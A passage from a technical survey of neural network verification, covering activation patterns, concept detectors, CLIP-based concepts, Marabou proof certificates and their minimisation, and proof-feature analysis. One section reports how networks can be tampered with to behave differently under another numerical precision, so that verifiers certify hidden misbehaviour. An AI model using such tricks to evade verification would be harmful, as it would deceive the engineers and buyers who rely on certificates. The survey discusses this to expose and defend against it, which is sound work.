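The network predicts class 1 when c − d is greater than d − c. The pattern "a active, b inactive" means that x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Then a = x1 − x2 and b = 0, so c = 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, and d = 0. The pattern can therefore be replaced by a property of the inputs: the network predicts class 1 whenever x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

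A pattern that fixes a set of neurons and all the neurons that feed into them translates into a convex region of inputs, bounded by linear inequalities. Such regions are usually tiny. In one of the ACAS Xu networks, a pattern over the fifth layer alone covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, and Gopinath and colleagues proved a stricter version of it. When they extended the pattern back to the inputs, they proved 3,600 separate regions, which together covered 5,532 inputs.

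They then fitted boxes inside the regions. One box gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 39,688 feet away, at a right angle to the aircraft's course, and flying in the opposite direction, with both speeds inside stated limits. An engineer can read that and judge whether it is sensible, but the box is very narrow because the direction can vary by only about one degree and the heading cannot vary at all. Another inferred property was that neither aircraft's speed affects the advice when the intruder is directly behind the aircraft at one particular distance and heading. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them.

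Patterns can also divide a long proof into two shorter ones, the first showing that the permitted inputs all produce the pattern and the second that the pattern always leads to the right output. For one ACAS Xu property, this reduced the running time from 31 minutes to 7. But the pattern constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so dividing the proof did not make it any clearer.

Shorter patterns would help and would also cover more inputs, since each neuron on the list is a condition that a picture can fail. The 2024 paper removes neurons one at a time, using Marabou to check after each removal whether the property still holds. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, the lists shrank from 712–751 neurons to 480–506, and coverage of the test pictures rose from 70–75% to 97–99%. (The starting figure for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% reported in 2023.) On VGG-19, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues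 could only estimate the patterns because no verifier could handle them. They left the meaning of individual neurons to future work, and without it a person still cannot compare a list of 480 neurons with a requirement.

### Attaching a detector for a human concept

In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, put a human concept into the property itself. They studied a network from the car maker Audi that converts a camera image into the next point to drive to and the direction the car should face there. The requirement was that if the road bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left. They proceeded in three steps:

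1. People label training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. A small second network, the detector, learns to predict these labels from the neuron values in one of the last layers of Audi's network.
3. The verifier searches for values of that layer for which the detector answers "yes" and the steering output is one of the forbidden ones.

The search leaves out all the earlier layers, which makes it feasible for a network that takes in whole camera images. But if the values in the chosen layer can be anything, the verifier finds combinations that no real image would produce. Limits computed from all possible pixel values have a similar problem because they allow for images of pure noise. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images and searched only between them. In some cases they also recorded limits on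 the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof depends on these limits holding on the road, so a monitor in the car has to check them and raise a warning when a value falls outside them.

Under this assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on such a bend, and they suspect the network is at fault.

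This method, like every other method that defines a concept by a learned component, can be criticized for proving the property over the wrong set of images. The proof covers the images that the detector classifies as showing a road that bends to the right, which are not exactly the images that do show one. False alarms are harmless here because they only add cases for the verifier to cover. A miss is worse because it leaves a real bend outside the proof.

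Cheng and colleagues first assume that a detector with no errors on the training images has none anywhere. They then drop this assumption and define γ as the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it. The guarantee now holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the steering was safe on any training images that the detector missed. They do not report a value for γ, and even a small value could mislead, because γ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses one in five of those, γ is only 1%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99%, although the proof leaves out a fifth of the bends. A better figure to report would be the share of bends that the detector misses.

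The detector may also miss the dangerous cases, because it uses the same inner layer from which Audi's network computes the steering. If glare prevents the earlier layers from picking up a bend, the steering is likely to be wrong and the detector is likely to output "no", so the proof wouldn't cover that image. Some concepts don't reach the layer at all. Cheng and colleagues found that the detector did little better than a coin flip for traffic in adjacent lanes. They attribute this to a network trained to steer discarding information that it doesn't need for steering.

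In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the detector a separate network that works directly from the image. In their example, if the detector finds a stop sign, the driving network must output "decelerate". They advise training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference detectors. This approach addresses shared errors better, but it makes verification harder because the verifier has to analyse two complete networks, starting from the pixels. The verifier also searches through every possible image, so it may find noise that the detector classifies as a stop sign and report a violation that would never occur on a road.

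A detector is also useful without a proof. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached detectors for body parts to networks that find pedestrians, then scored each image by the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Each statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. In one version of the scoring, if "this is an arm" has the value 0.9 and "there is a person here" has 0.2, the rule scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. A score this low can trigger an alarm, because the network may have overlooked a partly hidden pedestrian. The method is not formal verification, because it gives no guarantee about untested images.

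### Concepts from vision-language models

A detector of this kind needs labelled images for every new concept. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this by using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors of 512 numbers, and its training makes an image's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's. Mangal and colleagues represent "metallic" by averaging the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". An image counts as showing wheels more strongly than wings if its vector is closer in direction to the vector for "wheels" than to the one for "wings".

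The specification language Con_spec builds properties from comparisons between the strengths of concepts. For example, a property can require that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than the concept "wings". This is closer to what an engineer wants to know than local robustness, because it concerns whether the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, with 26,000 images in ten classes. ResNet18 has its own inner vector w, also of 512 numbers, so they fitted a linear conversion, z = Mw + d, that turns w into an approximation of CLIP's vector. This ResNet18's last layer is linear, and so is the comparison of two concepts once the length of z cancels out. A standard solver could therefore settle each property in seconds. They verified only the last layer, which turns 512 numbers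 into ten scores, together with the conversion to CLIP's vectors, though they conclude that proofs are possible even for very large models.

The conversion is also imperfect, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. CLIP correctly recognised one of these images as a plane, but ResNet18 labelled it a ship. The converted vector was also classified as a ship, so ResNet18's error carried over into the concepts meant for checking it.

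Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this way of measuring concepts. They argue that the measurement can be tested statistically, and that they would not attempt a proof about a concept that CLIP represents poorly. They drew up 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as "wheels" scoring higher than "wings" for trucks. On test images of trucks, most comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving the concept "text". They tried to verify only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images, and they expect larger vision-language models to do better. Their argument is partly convincing, but the test uses typical images and so may miss failures on the untypical images that a verifier searches for.

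The properties held only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues first drew a box around the vectors of all images that the network assigned to a class. They then used the method of Gopinath and colleagues to find groups of images with the same activation pattern, and drew a smaller box around each group. Of the 21 smaller boxes for trucks and cars, three satisfied every property checked, and each of those three contained a single input. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations in the other boxes to vectors that correspond to no realistic image. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), keeps the concept comparisons but replaces formal verification with statistical analysis, which it uses to locate faults and monitor networks in operation.

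### From an English sentence to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user write the requirement in English and use existing AI models to cross the embedding gap. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". The framework handles it in five stages:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation (covering it).
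2. Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a description, draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the result is "unknown".
4. A generator writes the property, in which only the pixels inside the box may change.
5. An ordinary verifier tries to prove it.

The evaluation used Statlog, a table of 1,000 German credit records, and CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Elboher and colleagues judged the results by hand.

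| Stage | Credit records | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model identifies the object or attribute | 98% | 85–98% |
| Language model identifies the operation | 98–100% | 95–98% |
| Detector locates the object, best single setting | 100% | 55% |
| Detector locates the object in at least one setting | – | 83% |

The 100% is unsurprising because locating an attribute in a table only means looking up its column. For the photographs, even the best setting failed almost half the time, and stricter thresholds lowered the success rate to 23% or 38%. The 83% assumes that somebody always picks the right setting. Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound recordings, but they did not implement its detector.

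The approval stage is a sensible safeguard against a wrong box because most people can see whether a box surrounds a beak. The evaluation included no user study, however, so how reliably they would do this is unknown. Even when the box is right, the generated property differs from the sentence about the beak. The sentence requires the bird to be classified correctly, but the property requires only that the label stay the same as for the original photograph. The bird classifier is right about 75% of the time, so for roughly one photograph in four, a proof would show that a wrong label is stable.

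The translation can also omit numbers. In another of the paper's examples, a credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50. Under the published instructions for credit records, the language model outputs only an attribute and an operation ("increase", "decrease" or "change"), so the 50 has to come from somewhere else. The instructions for images translate "even if the cars are not clear" as added noise, although the user may have meant fog. A mistake of this kind would not lower the success rates, because noise is the expected answer.

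Elboher and colleagues write that the framework preserves soundness and completeness. This is true of the last stage, where the verifier is as reliable as before, but not of the translation. Each property also still concerns a single photograph, so the verdict covers one bird in one picture even if the user who wrote "the bird" meant every bird.

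## What a proof certificate contains

Most neural network verifiers return little more than a one-word verdict. A counterexample can support a "violated" verdict, but few verifiers can produce a proof certificate to support a "proved" one. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that had it.

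A Marabou certificate is a tree that follows the case splits of the verifier's search. The root contains the query, which consists of the network's equations and the limits a counterexample would have to meet. Each leaf contains a short calculation showing that its case is impossible. If every leaf is correct and the splits cover every case, there is no counterexample.

### A certificate for the toy network

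The toy network with two neurons has a certificate small enough to read. Its inputs are x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], and a counterexample would be an input whose output y lies in [0.25, 0.5]. If f2 stands for the output of the second ReLU, so that y = f2, the linear parts of the network are three equations:

1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. −b2 − 2·f1 = 0
3. f2 − y = 0

This list omits the ReLUs because they are not linear. The tree handles them by splitting. Isac and colleagues use the same example with extra limits on the inner neurons, but the proof doesn't need those limits. Their tree has three leaves.

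| Case | What the case adds | Entry in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 = 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| First active, second inactive | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0, b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0 | f2 |
| Both active | f1 = b1, f2 = b2, b1 ≥ 0, b2 ≥ 0 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The numbers in (−1, 0, 0) are weights for the three equations. Multiplying the first equation by −1 and ignoring the others gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. Since x1 is at least 2, x2 is at most 1 and b1 is at most 0, the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. It can never be 0, so a counterexample cannot leave the first neuron inactive.

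The next leaf needs no weights. A counterexample must have y ≥ 0.25, and f2 equals y, but the neuron is inactive in this leaf, so f2 must be 0. The certificate only lists f2 as the variable with contradictory bounds.

When both neurons are active there are two more equations, b1 − f1 = 0 and b2 − f2 = 0, so the vector has five entries. It takes the first equation −2 times, the second once and b1 − f1 = 0 another −2 times:

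(−2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1) + (−b2 − 2·f1) + (−2·b1 + 2·f1) = −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2

This sum has to be 0, but it is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

Such a list of weights is called a Farkas vector, after a classical theorem about linear inequalities. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix A, and the variables form a list V with lower limits l and upper limits u. By Farkas' lemma, in the form Isac and colleagues use, either some V satisfies A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, or some list of weights w makes wᵀ·A·V negative for every V within the limits, but not both. An impossible leaf therefore always has a proof with one number per equation. Finding the weights can take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes a proof that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number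 of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers involved.

As Marabou searches, it builds a vector for each limit it derives, which stores the weights of the equations that justify that limit. In the toy network, b1 ≥ 1 follows from the first equation, so its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Then f1 ≥ 1 follows because f1 = b1, so its vector is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Finally, b2 = −2·f1 gives b2 ≤ −2, which contradicts b2 ≥ 0. The vector for b2 ≤ −2 is −2 times the previous one plus one copy of the second equation, or (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). These are the same limits that bound propagation found. Combining them into one vector saves a great deal of memory, because a search can tighten limits many thousands of times, but it also removes the intermediate steps that a human reader would follow.

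A person can explain the result by noting that b2 = −2·f1 is never positive, which holds for every input. But the certificate uses the bounds x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1 in two of its three leaves.

The format also allows a certificate that matches the human reason. This certificate splits only on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the limits on f2 contradict each other as before. If it is active, adding −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 and b2 − f2 = 0 gives −2·f1 − f2 = 0, which is impossible because f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ 0.25 make the left side at most −0.25. This tree has two leaves and never uses x1 or x2, so a reader could see that the input limits are irrelevant. But a checker accepts either tree, and the verifier stops at whichever contradiction it reaches first.

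### Lemmas and the size of real certificates

Certificates for real networks also contain lemmas. Suppose f = ReLU(b) and the verifier has derived f ≤ 5. Then b ≤ 5, but no weighted sum of linear equations can express this step. The certificate therefore records it as a lemma, which consists of a Farkas vector for f ≤ 5, the rule that the verifier applied and the new limit on b. Marabou has eight such rules for ReLUs. It records each derived lemma immediately, before it is clear whether the proof will need it.

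Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the average certificate for the ACAS Xu networks contained 302,021 vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each vector has about 600 entries in the encoding the paper describes, although many are zero.

Their method for shrinking a certificate starts at a leaf and works backwards. The program computes the leaf's weighted sum, which uses the upper limit of each variable with a positive weight and the lower limit of each variable with a negative weight. If one of these limits came from a lemma, the program marks that lemma as needed and repeats the analysis on the lemma's vector. Once the verifier has finished a part of the tree, it deletes the unmarked lemmas there. This reduced the average ACAS Xu certificate to 59,231 vectors.

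A further reduction uses slack in the contradictions. Replacing a lemma's limit with the looser original limit raises a leaf's weighted sum. If the sum starts at −2 or lower and the total increase is less than 2, the sum stays negative and the leaf no longer needs the replaced lemmas. The program tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first, which removes as many as possible from each vector. This lowered the average to 52,890. A variant that starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others lowered it to 53,145.

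The table gives average certificate sizes for all six benchmarks in the study.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Vectors at first | Unused lemmas removed | Slack used too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 |
| Wine types (MaxLeaky) | 112 | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 |
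| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 |

The averages for ACAS Xu probably understate the problem, because they include only properties that every version of the tool could settle. Reducing the proofs is very useful for machine processing. Without reduction, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107. When slack was used too, the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took about 11% longer.

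### Why a shorter certificate is not an explanation

The reduction helps a human reader much less. The robot navigation networks have only 32 hidden neurons, yet their reduced certificates contain about 8,000 vectors. At one minute per vector, a person would need more than 130 hours to read one of these certificates and about 880 hours to read one for ACAS Xu.

The method does only so much for readability because it never removes leaves or changes the vectors. It keeps every leaf because each one excludes a case that nothing else excludes. The ACAS Xu certificates in the 2022 experiments had about 13,000 leaves on average, so they would be far too long to read even without lemmas. Because the vectors stay the same, a proof can still contain irrelevant material after the method has shortened it as much as it can.

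An example in the 2025 paper illustrates this. The output of a small network is y = f2 + 2·f3, and the property is that y never falls to −1 or below. The reason is simple: f2 and f3 both come out of ReLUs, so y cannot be negative. The verifier's vector, however, mixes this equation with another one, b3 = f1, and produces

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0

The verifier had also derived two lemmas. The program correctly deletes both because the proof needs neither. But it leaves f1 and b3 in the equation, even though they are unnecessary. Without them, −2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y is at most −2, which is already a contradiction. A reader of the reduced certificate would look for f1's role in the proof, although it has none. Isac and colleagues suggest changing the vectors to remove more lemmas as future work.

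Better vectors would make individual leaves clearer, but they would not give the neurons names or say why the case splits fall where they do. (Researchers who want proofs with more meaning look for the features a proof rests on, or use knowledge of the network's workings to write a compact proof.)

Reduction methods probably can't make every proof short, because some true properties have no short proof in any format unless NP equals co-NP. Each Farkas vector is short, so in Marabou's format the length must come from the number of leaves and lemmas. But this is a worst-case limit, and it doesn't show that a proof for a network with 32 neurons needs 8,000 vectors.

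### Grounds for trusting the verdict

A certificate gives engineers a reason to believe a verdict without trusting the verifier. In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT and CORA reported "proved" for properties with hidden counterexamples. No valid certificate exists for a false property, so a correct checker would have rejected any they supplied for these. Checking certificates would also show whether ACT's 200 proofs about vision transformers are genuine, but Marabou's certificate format does not cover the smooth functions in these networks.

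A checker can be much simpler than a verifier because it does not search. It confirms that the root matches the query and then walks through the tree. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a single neuron. It compares each lemma with the list of permitted rules and recomputes the weighted sum at each leaf.

Isac and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves because the recorded vector did not lead to a contradiction, probably due to rounding in the verifier. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 properties. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one accounted for many of the rejections.

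Isac and colleagues then passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one impossible in under 20 seconds. Marabou's results were therefore right, although some of its recorded proofs were wrong. The experiment also suggests using a fast verifier for most leaves and a slower, more exact solver for the few that fail the proof check. Writing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time.

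The low overhead is partly misleading because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proof steps. An engineer who wants a certificate may therefore have to use a slower verifier. The researchers left on Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before recording starts, so the certificate does not cover mistakes made there.

The checker is also a program and can have bugs. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and rounds its numbers, as the verifier does. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a replacement called Imarabou in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imarabou computes with exact numbers. Its developers used Imandra to prove that a valid Farkas vector rules out a leaf, that the two branches of a split together cover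 every possibility, and that all eight ReLU rules are correct. They left for future work the theorem that combines these results to show that the query has no counterexample whenever Imarabou accepts a certificate.

Exactness made checking much slower. On 90 certificates for a robot navigation network, Marabou's own checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures they chose because these are easy to reason about, and that other structures would be faster. At its present speed, Imarabou looks impractical for the much larger ACAS Xu certificates.

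*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that does not depend on any particular verifier. The solver can use fast, rounded arithmetic as long as it writes its final weights as fractions, which a checker can multiply and add exactly. The proposal also includes rules for putting certificates into a standard form, which keeps them compact.

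Another approach is to write the certificate for a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a certificate in two parts. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that its outputs include every output of the original, so the property also holds for the original.

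The simplification removes groups of neurons with similar ranges and replaces their combined effect with an interval. In one of the paper's examples, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed into the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45, so the simplified network adds this interval to its output in place of the three neurons. If the interval is too wide to prove the property, the program restores some detail and tries again.

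Elboher and colleagues expect their method to produce smaller certificates, but they had not implemented or tested it when they described it in June 2025. Even if it does, the proofs may not be much clearer, because the method groups neurons with similar ranges, and neurons with similar ranges may do different things.

### What a valid certificate can miss

A certificate can be correct and still describe a different network from the one in the aircraft or car. Marabou's certificates apply to a function of exact real numbers, but the deployed network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated the danger with a search program that, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount, finds inputs for which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the exact one.

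Using the same numerical precision in the verifier and the deployed network would prevent Jia and Rinard's attack, but the two could still compute different results, because the order of additions matters in floating-point arithmetic. With the usual 64-bit numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many units that work in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results can change from one run to the next.

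In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a deployed network can produce a value outside the limits a verifier correctly computes for the exact network, even when the verifier carefully allows for its own rounding. They tested eight verifiers on image classifiers deliberately altered to behave differently in different computing environments. All eight reported robustness for an altered network that mislabelled more than 99% of the test images at another numerical precision.

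Exact arithmetic in the verifier or checker does not help, because it only makes the result about the exact network more reliable. Imarabou would correctly accept a valid certificate for an altered network, since the exact version of that network has the property.

These failures occurred because someone tampered with the network, so they do not imply that ordinary verified networks often misbehave. Without tampering, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when a property holds by a narrow margin. Engineers can guard against them by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, if they know how large the errors can become. The result is more worrying for a company that buys a network from a supplier, because a certificate alone cannot rule out hidden behaviour of this kind.

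Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which the problem becomes manageable, though they offer no verifier that solves it. If the hardware always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order and apply the same rounding, so its limits hold for the deployed network. Another option is whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order as long as no number becomes too large for its format. Many deployed networks already use 8-bit whole numbers to save memory, although verifying them requires different methods.

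Rounding is only one of the differences between the verified network and the one that runs. Verifiers usually work on a copy of the network in the ONNX format, and nobody has proved that the conversion is faithful. ONNX also does not specify the order of additions. The software that runs the network may merge layers for speed or choose between several algorithms for the same operation. Components outside the network, such as the camera, add further variation. Cordeiro and colleagues cite measurements by Cidon and colleagues in which accuracy differed by 6% across the whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

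George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap in *TorchLean* by giving the network a single definition in Lean, another language that is also a theorem prover. TorchLean uses this definition to run the network, to compute limits on its neurons and to check certificates from outside verifiers, including linear relaxations from CROWN-family tools. It also rejects programs in which the dimensions of two layers do not match. George and colleagues point out that programming mistakes, such as treating the edges of an image differently in two versions of a network, can leave a certificate valid but make it apply to the wrong computation. A shared definition prevents many of these mistakes. However, a network that runs on the fast routines for graphics processors still depends on code that nobody has proved correct.

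## Finding the learned features a proof rests on

A certificate lets an engineer check a proof, but it doesn't show which learned features the proof depends on. A network may keep the label "3" for every permitted version of a picture because of neurons that react to the digit's shape, or because of neurons that react to the empty corners. The verdict is "proved" in both cases. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) proposed a way to tell the two apart. The method picks out the few neurons that matter most to the proof, then draws a heat map of the pixels that affect each one. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at a workshop on formal verification. A revised version with the same title (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) used a different verifier, added new comparisons and renamed the algorithm from SuPFEx to ProFIt.

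### Proof features and sufficient sets

The method analyzes only the last layer before the output. By then the network has turned the pixels into a list of learned features, one per neuron, and the output layer computes weighted sums of these features. Banerjee and colleagues took this view of a network from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021), which used it to study decisions about single inputs.

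For each neuron in this layer, a verifier derives a range [l, u] that contains the neuron's value for every permitted input. Banerjee and colleagues call this range a proof feature. The ranges only summarize the proof, because many verifiers also track how neurons vary together.

Pruning a proof feature means setting its neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that the neuron no longer affects the output. A set of features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove the property with all the others pruned.

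For example, let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and suppose that the output layer computes it as 3a − b + 0.5c. The verifier has found that a lies in [1, 2], b in [0, 1] and c in [0, 0.5]. The property is that the margin is never negative. Its smallest possible value is 3·1 − 1 + 0.5·0 = 2, so the property holds. (A classifier with ten labels has nine rivals, and therefore nine margins.)

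To rank the features, Banerjee and colleagues ask how much the lower limit on the margin could change if a feature were pruned. The exact answer requires checking every sufficient set that contains the feature, and there may be exponentially many. They therefore use an upper bound that takes one multiplication per neuron:

priority of feature i = |CᵀW[:,i]| · max(|l|, |u|)

W[:,i] lists the weights from neuron i to the outputs. C combines the outputs into the margin, with 1 for the correct label and −1 for the rival. CᵀW[:,i] is therefore the neuron's weight in the margin, which is 3, −1 or 0.5 in the example. The second factor is the largest absolute value the neuron can reach. The priorities are 3·2 = 6, 1·1 = 1 and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25. The first feature is sufficient by itself, because 3a never falls below 3.

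### The halving search

The algorithm sorts the features by priority and tests whether the property still holds with only the top half. If it does, the algorithm discards the bottom half and continues within the top half. If the property fails, it keeps the whole top half permanently and searches the bottom half for the other features the proof needs. After one full run to compute the ranges, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs at most 11 further verifier calls, whereas pruning one feature at a time could take 1,000. These calls take little compute because only the output layer has changed. On a network with 10 million parameters, the search took about six seconds without a graphics processor. The method can't handle networks that are too large for the verifier. In 2024 these included vision transformers and classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

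The procedure amounts to a binary search for a cut-off point in the ranking, so it always keeps the top k features for some k. It can miss a much smaller set, because the priority does not depend on whether a feature counts for or against the label. Suppose that b had the weight −7, and that c had the weight 1 and the range [5, 5.5]. The margin would be at least 3 − 7 + 5 = 1, and the priorities of a, b and c would be 6, 7 and 5.5. Feature b would rank first even though it counts against the correct label. Neither b alone nor b with a would be sufficient, so the algorithm would keep all three features, although a alone is sufficient. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the result is always sufficient, but describe it only as approximately minimal.

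### How many features remain

For the 2023 version, Banerjee and colleagues picked 500 random test images for each network, tried to prove local robustness with a verifier called DeepZ, and analysed the proofs that succeeded. One network classified MNIST digits and had 1,000 neurons in the layer before the output. It was trained on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. DeepZ proved 410 of the 500 properties at ε = 0.02. For those proofs, the algorithm kept an average of 5.57 of the 1,000 features, with a median of 3.

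In 2024 they used the first 500 test images and the verifier α-CROWN, and the average for this network became 6.02. They also ran the search with features ranked randomly and with features ranked by how much the verifier's output changes when each is changed slightly. The table gives the averages for ε = 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2/255 on CIFAR-10. Certified training uses a verifier's limits to make the network easier to verify, and combined training adds adversarial examples.

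| Network | Proofs | Neurons in layer | Kept, random ranking | Kept, gradient ranking | Kept, priority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 459 | 100 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 415 | 1,000 | 93.3 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, combined | 480 | 100 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, certified | 482 | 100 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 277 | 100 | 30.4 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
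| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 298 | 100 | 31.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 267 | 250 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 265 | 256 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The priority ranking is clearly better than the alternatives, but "6 out of 1,000" makes the reduction look more impressive than it is. In the 2023 experiments, a simple estimate cut the 1,000 features to 218 by removing those that contribute nothing anywhere in the region, plus a few more that could be dropped without using up the margin. A random ranking leaves 93, and for the certified CIFAR-10 network it leaves only 8, compared with 5 for the priority ranking. Many different small sets must therefore be sufficient, and the one the algorithm returns may not be special.

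Different verifiers give similar rankings. In 2023, Banerjee and colleagues compared DeepZ with plain interval arithmetic on the robustly trained networks. The two methods gave the same top feature in 98–100% of cases and the same complete set in 82–97%. In a 2024 comparison, DeepZ and α-CROWN gave the same top feature in at least 97% of cases and the same top ten in 80–98%. Some agreement is expected, because one of the two factors in the priority is the neuron's weight, which is the same for every verifier. The comparisons also cover only properties that both verifiers could prove. Banerjee and colleagues note that two networks with identical outputs can still have different proof features if their architectures differ.

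### What pruning leaves out

In the worked example, pruning raised the lower limit on the margin from 2 to 3, because b counted against the correct label. The sufficient set therefore proves the property for the pruned network, which is more robust than the real one. In the real network, a ≥ 1 guarantees a margin of at least 0 only because b never exceeds 3, a limit the verifier had to establish. An engineer who reads only "a is at least 1" misses the limit on b, which the argument needs.

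This will happen often, so small sufficient sets are much less surprising than they first appear. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so a neuron with a negative weight in the margin can only lower the margin. Pruning such neurons removes the evidence against the label, and the margin then can't be negative unless the constants in the output layer favour the rival. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if they don't, even the empty set is sufficient, and their algorithm then returns the smallest non-empty set it finds. With nine rivals the condition is harder to meet, because a feature that helps against one may hurt against another.

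*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses a stricter definition for explaining single decisions. A dropped feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and the remaining features must still guarantee the label. In the modified example, a alone would no longer be enough, because 3a is at most 6 and the margin would be negative with b = 1 and c = 0. Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of cats, dogs and birds with 512 features, and their best search kept 354 on average. The experiments differ too much to compare this number directly with the sets of five or six, and the range from 0 to 1 is probably wider than a verifier's limits for one small region. Still, much of the gap likely comes from the definition. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) also requires every input that matches the explanation to receive the same label.

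Other ways of shortening a proof avoid the problem. Isac and colleagues delete unused lemmas from a certificate, which leaves the network and the property unchanged. Geng and colleagues remove neurons from an activation pattern. Each removed neuron may be in either state, so the shorter pattern gives a more general property of the same network.

A sufficient set may also leave out features that the network relies on just as much. Wong and colleagues measured this for accuracy, without any proofs. A standard ImageNet classifier was right 74% of the time using all its features, 58% using only the ten with the largest weights for each class, and 55% using only the rest. Either group alone preserved most of the accuracy, so a list of the top ten would give a misleading picture of the network.

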